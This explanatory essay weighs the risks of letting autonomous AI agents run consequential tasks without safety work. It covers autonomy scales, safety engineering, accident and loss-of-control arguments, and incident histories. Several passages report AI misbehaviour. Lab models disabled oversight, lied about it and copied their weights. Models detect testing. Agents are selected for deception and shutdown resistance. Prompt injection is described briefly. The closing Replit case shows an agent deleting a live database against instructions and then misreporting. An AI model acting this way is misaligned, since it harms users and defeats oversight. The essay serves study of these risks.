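# Giving autonomous AI systems control of consequential tasks without adequate safety: the arguments on both sides

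## What does it mean to give an AI system control of a consequential task?

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most of the systems now under discussion are AI agents. They run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code, and they act through software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database connection. An agent with access to a hospital's records can change a patient's prescription itself, while a chatbot that answers a question about the medication leaves a person to act on the answer.

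Organisations already give AI systems work that matters. CISA (2026), the civilian cyber security agency of the United States, announced joint guidance with five partner agencies on 1 May 2026 and described AI agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments. Some people argue that it is dangerous to let highly capable AI systems run consequential tasks without adequate safety work. Others reply that such deployment will happen regardless, and that companies and governments will ignore safety efforts in practice. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "autonomous", "consequential" and "adequate" each have a loose everyday sense and a narrower one that an outsider can check.

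### Degrees of autonomy

A kettle that switches off when the water boils acts without human help, but few people would call it autonomous. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* use this example to distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous", and reserve "autonomous" mainly for systems that work in an open environment, choose from a very large range of options and face real uncertainty about the situation. By that test, a relay that disconnects customers whenever the power grid's frequency falls below a set value is automatic, while software that chooses which district to disconnect based on the weather, demand and known faults is autonomous.

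Autonomy comes in degrees. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels, based on how much of a program's behaviour the language model controls. The clinic in the last column is an invented example.

| Level | What the model does | Who decides what | In a program that handles a clinic's mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces text that has no effect on what the program does next | People decide everything | The program displays a summary of each message |
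| Router | Picks between paths that a programmer wrote | People decide how each step works; the system decides when it runs | The model labels a message urgent or routine, and the program follows the matching path |
| Tool call | Picks a tool and fills in its inputs | People decide which functions the program performs; the system decides how | The model calls the booking tool with a name and a date |
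| Multi-step agent | Controls whether the program takes another step | People decide which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how | The model reads, books and replies, and continues until its output marks the request as settled |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system | The model writes and runs a program that rearranges the whole calendar, a function no programmer had provided |

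It is unclear whether any current system has reached the top level. Coding agents write and run new code every day, which seems to qualify them, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of rival scales, treats fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Constraints probably explain the difference. Mitchell and colleagues limit their objection to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent inside a sealed test environment, with access to one folder, does not fit that description.

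Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, and points to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers now share. For AI agents, the framework adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Unlike Mitchell and colleagues' scale, this one measures the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

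Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between these roles by imagining the same model, with the same tools and computer, receiving the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms and summarises a document on request. When the user is an approver, the agent plans and does the research alone, and asks the user for a password or for confirmation of the report's format. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

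A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before each action. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. It has a lot of autonomy but can do very little, and its mistakes might not matter to anyone. How much a mistake matters also depends on the task.

### What makes a task consequential

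A task is consequential if a wrong action can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. How consequential it is depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly it follows the action, and how many people it affects. Speed matters because it determines how long someone has to notice the mistake and stop it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA announced, similarly advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Safety engineers define risk as severity multiplied by probability, but likelihood is better assessed separately from the task, because the probability of a wrong action depends on the system that performs the task and on the precautions around it. The four properties describe what is at stake before anyone has chosen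 a system.

Drafting an email scores low on all four, because a bad draft sits in a folder until a person reads it. Sending the email is different, because a sent message can't be reliably recalled. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts an email to a customer among irreversible actions in its research on agents. But most such emails do little harm, so irreversibility alone does not make a task consequential.

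Changing a live hospital database, which doctors and nurses read while they treat people, is harder to classify. One wrong allergy entry can kill a patient, and a faulty change to a whole table can put thousands at risk. The harm may take minutes or days to occur, which leaves time to catch the error, but a wrong dose in a record looks much like a right one, and nothing may prompt anyone to check. Technicians can restore the table from a backup, but they cannot take back a drug that a nurse gave in the meantime.

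Shutting down part of a power grid scores high on severity, speed and number of people affected. The power goes out at once, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom depend on medical equipment at home. Engineers can usually restore the supply within hours, but they can't undo any deaths. Unlike in the other two tasks, waiting for approval can be the wrong action, because operators sometimes have to disconnect one district within seconds to save the rest of the network.

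### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Designers of such systems use three phrases to describe the human role. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve an action before it happens, as when a pharmacist confirms each change to a medication record. A human is "on the loop" if they watch the system act and can step in, as when the pharmacist sees the changes being made and can halt them. The human is "out of the loop" if nobody approves the actions or watches them in time to intervene. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "out of the loop" for the highest of its four levels of autonomy.

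The user roles in Feng and colleagues' scale only roughly match these phrases. The approver is in the loop for actions that trigger a request, but out of it for the many others. The observer, who has a log and an off-switch, is on the loop only in the weakest sense.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a software tool by an agent, from the traffic of the company's business customers. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. In 73%, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way, which is a looser standard than approving every action. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. The figures cover only one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's own model classified the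 calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, so the averages are weak evidence about hospitals or power grids.

Anthropic also found that people move from being in the loop towards being on the loop as they gain experience. Its coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve each action by default. New users switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures don't measure how well people in either role catch errors.

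### Safety work and safety neglect

Accusing a company of neglecting safety is meaningful only if there is a list of things the company should have done. Safety engineering provides one. Two recent documents cover most of it, the agencies' guidance and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which presents a University of York method by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). Suppose a hospital wants an agent to correct medication records in its live database.

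The work starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as a combination of an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the system. For the hospital, one example might be that a patient changes wards, two patients on the new ward share a surname, and the agent merges their records. No component has failed in this scenario, which is why the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique for finding dangers that arise from the interaction of people, software and equipment.

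Testing comes next, and it has to resemble the conditions of use. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to describe the conditions under which they claim the system is safe, in enough detail to expose gaps. In their example, a description of an office robot's surroundings lists "walls" and "doors" but doesn't mention translucent ones, which some sensors cannot detect. The hospital's equivalent would be testing on tidy, complete records when the real ones have blank fields and old abbreviations.

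Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm from problems that testing missed. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it. An agent permitted only to install updates could not have deleted the logs. Monitoring must also show people what the agent is doing while they can still respond, and the agencies advise keeping the logs where the agent cannot alter them.

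The system also needs a fallback for situations its developers did not plan for. Hawkins and colleagues call this a minimum risk strategy. They model it on the "safe mode" of a satellite that has lost contact with the ground. The satellite turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. For the database agent, the fallback could be to stop, restore the last good version and alert a pharmacist. Handing control to a person counts as a fallback only if that person can take over in time.

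A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and that sectors including aviation, cars and health have since adopted it. The paper stresses that a proper safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system is retired. It criticises much of the recent work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the moment of release. It points out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, of which testing is one part.

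Safety neglect means deploying a system without the testing, limits, monitoring and fallback that its possible harms require. An agent that drafts emails needs very little of this, while one that edits hospital records needs all of it. An inspector can ask to see the hospital's list of hazards, test results, permission settings, logs and a rehearsal of the fallback. A hospital with none of these is neglecting safety by any standard. Even if it has them all, the inspector still has to review them, because a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

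Where to draw the line between those extremes is a matter of judgement. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" out of their method because it depends on law, ethics and the public's tolerance of risk. The agencies are stricter for now, advising organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, a hospital that gave an agent control of its live records today would be going too far, even if it had done all the safety work described above.

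### Three claims that people run together

The dispute contains three separate claims. AI safety researchers and safety engineers typically make the first, that giving AI systems control of consequential tasks without adequate safety work is dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues go further and oppose building fully autonomous agents at all. The cyber security agencies hold a more guarded version, telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

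The second claim is that the handover is inevitable. It tends to come from executives, investors and officials who reason from competition between companies or states. It also appeals to people drawn to technological determinism, the view that physical and economic constraints, rather than choices, determine which technologies appear and spread. The third claim is that safety work will be ignored. Critics of voluntary corporate promises often say this, and so do a fair number of safety researchers, usually as a complaint.

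The first claim is that if an organisation gives an AI system control of a consequential task without adequate safety, serious harm becomes much more likely. The other two are predictions about what organisations will do. Predicting that organisations will do this is not evidence against the first claim, just as the fact that some people will drive drunk tonight doesn't make drunk driving safer. A person can consistently accept all three claims, and anyone who does should expect more harm than someone who accepts only the first.

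The two predictions are also independent. An industry could hand over every task it has and still test every system thoroughly, and a company could neglect safety in a deployment that its regulator could easily have blocked. Different evidence bears on each prediction. A lasting case in which organisations had the means and the motive to hand over control but held back would count against inevitability. Companies that give up money, time or performance for safety count against the claim that safety work will be ignored. Feng and colleagues' argument weakens one argument for inevitability, since a more capable model does not have to run with less supervision. It leaves open whether developers will choose to supervise when their customers prefer speed.

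The sides do disagree about what to do. Someone who concludes from "it will happen anyway" that safety work is pointless also assumes that safety work by some organisations changes nothing while others skip it. None of the three claims includes that assumption.

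## Why would it be dangerous to do this without safety work?

People who think neglecting safety is dangerous make two arguments. The first is that an AI system could make a mistake that nobody catches in time, causing an accident that hurts people. The second is that people could lose control of an AI system, meaning they could not reliably direct, limit or stop it. Someone can accept the first argument and still find the second far-fetched, because it requires stronger assumptions about how capable AI systems will become and how much people will hand over to them.

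### The accident argument

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned that machines may act faster than people can correct them. If nobody can interfere before a machine has finished, he reasoned, its users had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. The accident argument builds on that warning:

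1. Any AI system that performs a consequential task will sometimes take a wrong action.
2. In such a task, some wrong actions cause serious harm that is hard to undo.
3. An autonomous system acts without a person approving each action, and often too fast for anyone to notice a mistake and correct it.
4. Testing, limits, monitoring and a fallback make wrong actions rarer, or stop them before they do much harm.

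Therefore, an organisation that gives such a system a consequential task without this work makes serious harm much more likely.

The argument applies even to AI systems that are neither malicious nor very intelligent. Premise 2 follows from the definition of a consequential task. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because neglecting safety work would do no harm if the work were ineffective. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that current methods reduce failures but that no combination of them ensures the reliability that critical domains need. This is enough to support premise 4, which requires only that safety work helps. It also means that an organisation could do all the available safety work and still have good reason to keep an AI system away from some tasks.

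Four mechanisms explain how ordinary mistakes turn into serious harm.

### Errors that accumulate

Suppose an agent makes an uncorrected error in 1% of its steps, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance that it completes a 100-step task without an uncorrected error is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 90%.

Checking an agent's work can reduce its rate of uncorrected errors. If an agent errs in 1% of its steps but a check catches nine errors out of ten, its uncorrected rate is 0.1%, the same as if the model made a tenth as many errors and had no check. But longer tasks can cancel out this gain. At a rate of 0.1%, a task of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of being free of uncorrected errors.

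Real agents often fail on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. In October 2026, the agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

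These figures don't fit the simple multiplication very well. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, an agent that succeeded in 46% of tasks would succeed in about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimates 35%. The March figures show a similar gap, with 5% expected and 13% estimated. Perhaps the agents catch some of their own mistakes, or researchers delegate a long task only when it is straightforward. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The multiplication explains why long tasks are hard, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular agent will fail.

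A success rate of 46% is tolerable at OpenAI, where a failed research task usually wastes only some of a researcher's time, but not in a hospital that lets an agent edit medication records unsupervised. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly criticizes a popular measure of progress, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, because a 50% success rate doesn't show what the model can do reliably. The hospital would need to know what length of task the agent can complete with no more than one failure in 10,000 attempts, which a chart of 50% success rates doesn't show.

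An AI system's failures are more dangerous when its work looks successful. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Automatic checks may miss these mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test in which human evaluators judge whether an agent's work on 240 real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent passed on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test began less than eight months earlier. When the researchers replaced the human evaluators with AI judges, GPT-5.5's score came out almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building,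 but its 3D model was flawed. Catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry.

The multiplication also treats every error as separate, but agents build on their earlier steps, so one error can cause others. Mitchell and colleagues call these cascading errors. For example, if an agent opens the wrong patient's file at step 3 and then makes 20 otherwise correct entries, that one error puts 20 false facts in a medical record.

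### Goals that leave out what matters

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked, because people leave most of their wishes unstated. An office manager who asks an assistant to clear the afternoon for a meeting doesn't add that someone still has to collect the children from school.

UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays a report on ShellBench, a recent test that gives agents personal tasks in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and chats. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents failed to take account of a school pick-up. In 40.3% of attempts at another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments. Overall, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. They also did so in about 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result, which a manager who looked only at results would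 have approved. The researchers didn't test the software that companies wrap around their own consumer products, so those products may do better or worse.

Training can introduce the same problem. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misspecification" for when developers or users set a goal that only imperfectly captures what they meant. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained models using people's feedback on the models' answers. Because the feedback rewarded answers that looked correct, the models became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers.

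Training can also go wrong when the goal is sound, if the system learns the wrong lesson from its examples. Bengio and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation". Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. They could not have detected the problem from the agent's behaviour during training, because "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had always led to the same actions. A hospital that tests its agent only on tidy records could miss a similar problem.

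### Speed

Wiener's warning concerns the time between a wrong action and its correction, when an agent can keep repeating the mistake. Suppose a hospital's agent makes 600 changes an hour to medication records, and 1% of them are wrong. A pharmacist who reviews the log at the end of an eight-hour shift will be looking for 48 wrong entries among 4,800, and nurses may have already acted on some of them. If the agent made only 20 changes an hour with the same error rate, there would be one or two wrong entries.

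Safety work can shorten the delay or slow the agent down. Requiring the agent to stop after every 50 changes until someone has checked a sample would limit the expected damage from any one batch to half a wrong entry, but it would also remove much of the benefit of using the agent. Some tasks, such as disconnecting a district to save the rest of a power grid, don't allow a pause, so nearly all the safety work has to happen before the system acts.

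### Failures that many operators share

If 1,000 hospitals each run an agent that has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, an average of one hospital a day will have a failure. That average is the same whether or not the failures are independent, but correlated failures can hit many hospitals on the same day.

If 1,000 hospitals each have their own AI system, and each system fails independently on one day in 1,000, most days will have two failures or fewer. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. But if all the hospitals use the same model, and whatever makes it fail in one makes it fail in all of them, then all 1,000 will fail together on one day in 1,000 and none will fail on the other days.

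The second pattern is much worse for patients. A hospital with a broken system can usually send patients to its neighbours or borrow their staff, but not if they all have the same problem. The shared flaw is also harder to discover in advance. With one bad day in every 1,000, there is a 69% chance that a full year passes without a failure, and a regulator could easily conclude from that year that the system was safe.

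Real systems fall between these extremes. Hospitals that share a model still have different records, permissions and staff, and one repair to the shared model can fix every copy. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, but say that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. The concern is more serious when someone causes the failure on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. An attacker who finds wording that works on one hospital's agent can try it on the other 999 the same day.

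### The loss-of-control argument

In the accident argument, people can still switch the system off afterwards and repair what they can. The loss-of-control argument concerns a situation in which they no longer can. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People and organisations hand more tasks to AI systems because it pays to do so.
2. As they do, they come to depend on the systems, and lose the skills, staff and institutions they would need to manage without them.
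3. Some of the systems, or the organisations that run on them, come to act against what people want.
4. By the time people try to correct this, taking back control is impossible, or costs more than they can bear.

Therefore, delegating more and more without adequate safety work could lead to a lasting loss of control.

The term "loss of control" has no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries, although a California law and a European code of practice already use the term. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That strict sense fits premise 4 and excludes accidents such as a runaway agent that an engineer can shut down in an afternoon.

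Some evidence for the first two premises comes from OpenAI itself. In October 2026 the typical researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, which suggests they would find the agents hard to do without. But the same researchers still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training work that summer after a security incident, which it could not have done if it had lost control.

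People can depend on a system without losing control of it. A modern city depends on electricity, but its government can still regulate the supplier, replace the managers or build a new power station. So premises 1 and 2 don't establish premise 4. For people to lose control, something must also stop them from redirecting the systems they depend on, and the main accounts differ on what that would be.

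*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes between "active" loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Active loss of control usually involves an AI that behaves as though it were pursuing a goal nobody gave it, which doesn't require the system to be conscious. Passive loss of control doesn't require this behaviour.

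### Hendrycks on competition and selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes, as a speculative story, a route that begins passively and becomes active. Companies first use AI systems for small jobs, and people check the results carefully. After months or years with nothing to correct, the companies drop the checks to save money. They then assign broader goals, such as "plan a new marketing campaign", and grant the access these require, including bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that don't, though whether competition really forces developers to neglect safety is a separate question. Dropping the checks is risky even if every manager is sensible. As the calculation about the 1,000 hospitals shows, systems that share a rare flaw would also run for a long time without failures.

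Hendrycks argues that natural selection could give AI systems aims of their own, which the dangers described so far don't require. Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads. AI agents will vary because companies will give them different goals and limits, and companies will copy the ones that do best. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so although it may rarely break the law, it will do better whenever doing so helps it and goes unnoticed. Over many rounds of copying, he argues, the most influential agents will be those that deceive people, gain power and resist being switched off. Some will become so enmeshed in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives that disconnecting them would do serious damage. Once AI systems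 also design their successors, people will lose influence over what those successors are like.

The obvious difficulty with Hendrycks's argument is that people do the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle and dogs for docility for thousands of years, and customers who want obedient software can refuse to buy any other kind, but only if they can tell the difference. If an agent cheats without getting caught, its owner thinks it is performing well and unknowingly rewards the cheating. The strength of the argument therefore depends a good deal on whether monitoring can detect such behaviour. If it can, selection could just as well favour agents that stay within their limits.

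### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI system ever seeks it. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another reason, which the paper calls easier to overlook, is that these institutions need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, so a government that ruins its population loses the revenue and soldiers it depends on.

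If AI systems do nearly all the work better and more cheaply than people, governments and companies no longer need people's labor. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or represented. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps very comfortable, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many can't afford basic necessities.

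This account also gives a reason people might be unable to reverse course. Companies and students stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, sometimes before the machines can do the work. After 20 years, a country might have few people left who could run its hospitals or tax system without AI, and those who wanted change would have little economic power to demand it. Dependence on AI would therefore differ from dependence on electricity, because a city that depends on electricity still needs its citizens, which gives them leverage.

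*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises arguments like this one for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The criticism matters because the protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe would survive if AI took over many jobs but left a large share of necessary work to people. In mid-2026 the best agent could do only about one freelance project in six to a professional standard, although that share had risen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that people might still benefit by owning capital or receiving government payments. They doubt that this would preserve people's influence, but they can't show that it wouldn't.

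The gradual disempowerment argument also only partly supports the claim that neglecting safety is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. A hospital could do all its safety work well and still contribute to the trend by employing fewer people. The argument is a reason to worry about delegation in general, and safety work on individual systems, as engineers understand it, addresses only part of that problem.

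### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control and set out three conditions for it. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving the people who monitor them, planning over long periods and surviving attempts to shut them down. They must also tend to use those capabilities in harmful ways. And people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so.

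A system's propensity to escape control usually comes from aims of its own, which arise through misspecified or misgeneralised goals. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could also instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe that AI should be free.

Laboratory studies have found early signs of these capabilities. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to a new server. These experiments show that models can behave this way when pushed to, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. In a February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues judged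 that AI systems did not yet pose an immediate risk of loss of control, because agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves. OpenAI's later figures suggest that agents are getting better at long tasks.

Experts disagree sharply about how serious the danger is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never be capable of causing it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

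Ordinary safety work is useful even while that disagreement continues. All three conditions have to hold, so removing one is enough, and the deployer directly controls the third, opportunity. Bengio and colleagues divide opportunity into the importance of the systems the AI can reach (criticality), its channels for affecting the world (access) and the actions it is authorised to take (permissions). An agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. A company can remove that ability without first settling whether the agent would misuse it. Testing is less dependable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently afterwards.

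### Does risk rise with the control that people give up?

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the more control a user cedes to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. They collected statements about what agents do from industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and harms by the values they affect, such as accuracy, consistency and efficiency. For each value, they asked what happens as autonomy increases.

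They found that some risks are present at every level of autonomy, because they come from the underlying language model, and that some grow with autonomy. Inaccuracy is present at every level and gets worse with autonomy. It produces a false sentence in a simple program, leads an agent that uses tools to the wrong tool, and compounds in an agent that runs many steps. For other values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An agent that needs less guidance can help a blind person find their way around busy staircases, but it can also encourage people to rely on it too much. They did a structured analysis of what could go wrong, but didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

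One objection is that risk depends on the task and the safeguards, and that autonomy as such has little to do with it. A rough formula shows what is at issue:

expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nobody catches it × harm that it does

An agent with much less autonomy than another can still be far more dangerous if its mistakes do more harm. For example, an agent that arranges someone's music collection without human review might take 10,000 actions a month. If 1% are wrong, 100 songs end up in the wrong playlist. Another agent might propose 10,000 changes a month to hospital prescriptions, also with 1% wrong. If a pharmacist must approve each change and catches 90% of the errors, ten wrong prescriptions a month still reach patients.

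Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, support this objection, perhaps unintentionally. They describe three levels of autonomy. The lowest is achieving set objectives, the middle is adapting to changes in the environment, and the highest is developing new objectives. They oppose the highest level without responsible human oversight, but they also say that a lethal weapon at the middle level could threaten humanity's existence without such oversight. If so, the task and the missing oversight matter more than the level of autonomy.

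The objection is right about comparisons between different tasks, but it is weaker when the task stays the same. If the hospital removes the pharmacist's approval and changes nothing else, the number of wrong prescriptions rises from 10 a month to 100. Approval is a safeguard, so giving an agent more autonomy usually removes one. An organisation can make up for this with tighter permissions, better monitoring or a smaller set of allowed actions, but then it has done the safety work required by the first claim. The power grid is an exception, because waiting for approval there can lead to deaths.

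Mitchell and colleagues' position is closer to the objection than their main claim suggests. They say that the balance of risks and benefits in partly autonomous systems depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the tasks and the nature of human involvement. It is hard to defend the unconstrained agents they oppose outright by appealing to safeguards, because an agent that can get past its constraints can also get past many of the safeguards.

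Adewumi and colleagues argue that the restriction should not expire as the technology improves, because some of their arguments will always apply. That seems too strong for the arguments about accidents, since an agent with a low enough error rate and a good enough record could deserve more freedom in a particular task. But greater reliability also tempts people to assign longer and more consequential tasks. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per step but its tasks are ten times as long, it finishes without errors about as often as before.

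## What has happened when autonomous systems were given control?

If the accident argument is right, some organisations that skipped safety work should have suffered serious harm that the work could have prevented. Investigators documented such cases long before AI agents existed. These older cases are better documented than accidents with AI agents, because public bodies with access to the companies' records and engineers examined them. For accidents with AI agents, the only accounts often come from the companies and users involved.

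### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges at high speed, without anyone approving each one. The router was automatic rather than autonomous by the University of York's test, because it followed fixed rules. On 1 August 2012, the router's errors cost Knight more than $460 million.

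The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and didn't retest the code. In July 2012 Knight wrote a replacement and reused the old code's software switch to turn the new code on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

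When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on the old code, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer had a working counter. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

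Knight lacked most of the safeguards an engineer would look for. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Staff monitored the positions on a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged on busy days. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails identifying the error, but staff didn't usually read such messages. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. While searching for the cause, its engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too.

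### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the new aircraft would handle like older 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a wrong sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

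In its October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee criticised Boeing for relying on a single sensor, for assuming that pilots would respond correctly to a fault, and for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had activated MCAS without warning the pilots, but had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off at the same time. In 2020 a US House committee reported that Boeing had concluded in its own analysis that a catastrophe was possible if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond.

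The software was only one of several causes. The Indonesian investigators also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and that the airline kept the aircraft in service after a similar fault on its previous flight. American investigators later objected that Ethiopia's report gave too little weight to the crew's actions. But safety engineers design for bad repairs and overloaded pilots, because both are common. Boeing has since added safeguards that the original MCAS appears to have lacked. The system now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

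Both cases support the accident argument, but MCAS and Knight's router followed fixed rules, so their failures are not evidence of how often a language model makes mistakes.

### AI agents in ordinary use

Replit sells a service that builds software from written requests. In July 2025 its coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after repeated instructions to make no changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among those with real data loss. According to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, the agent also fabricated records and wrongly told the customer that the database could not be restored.

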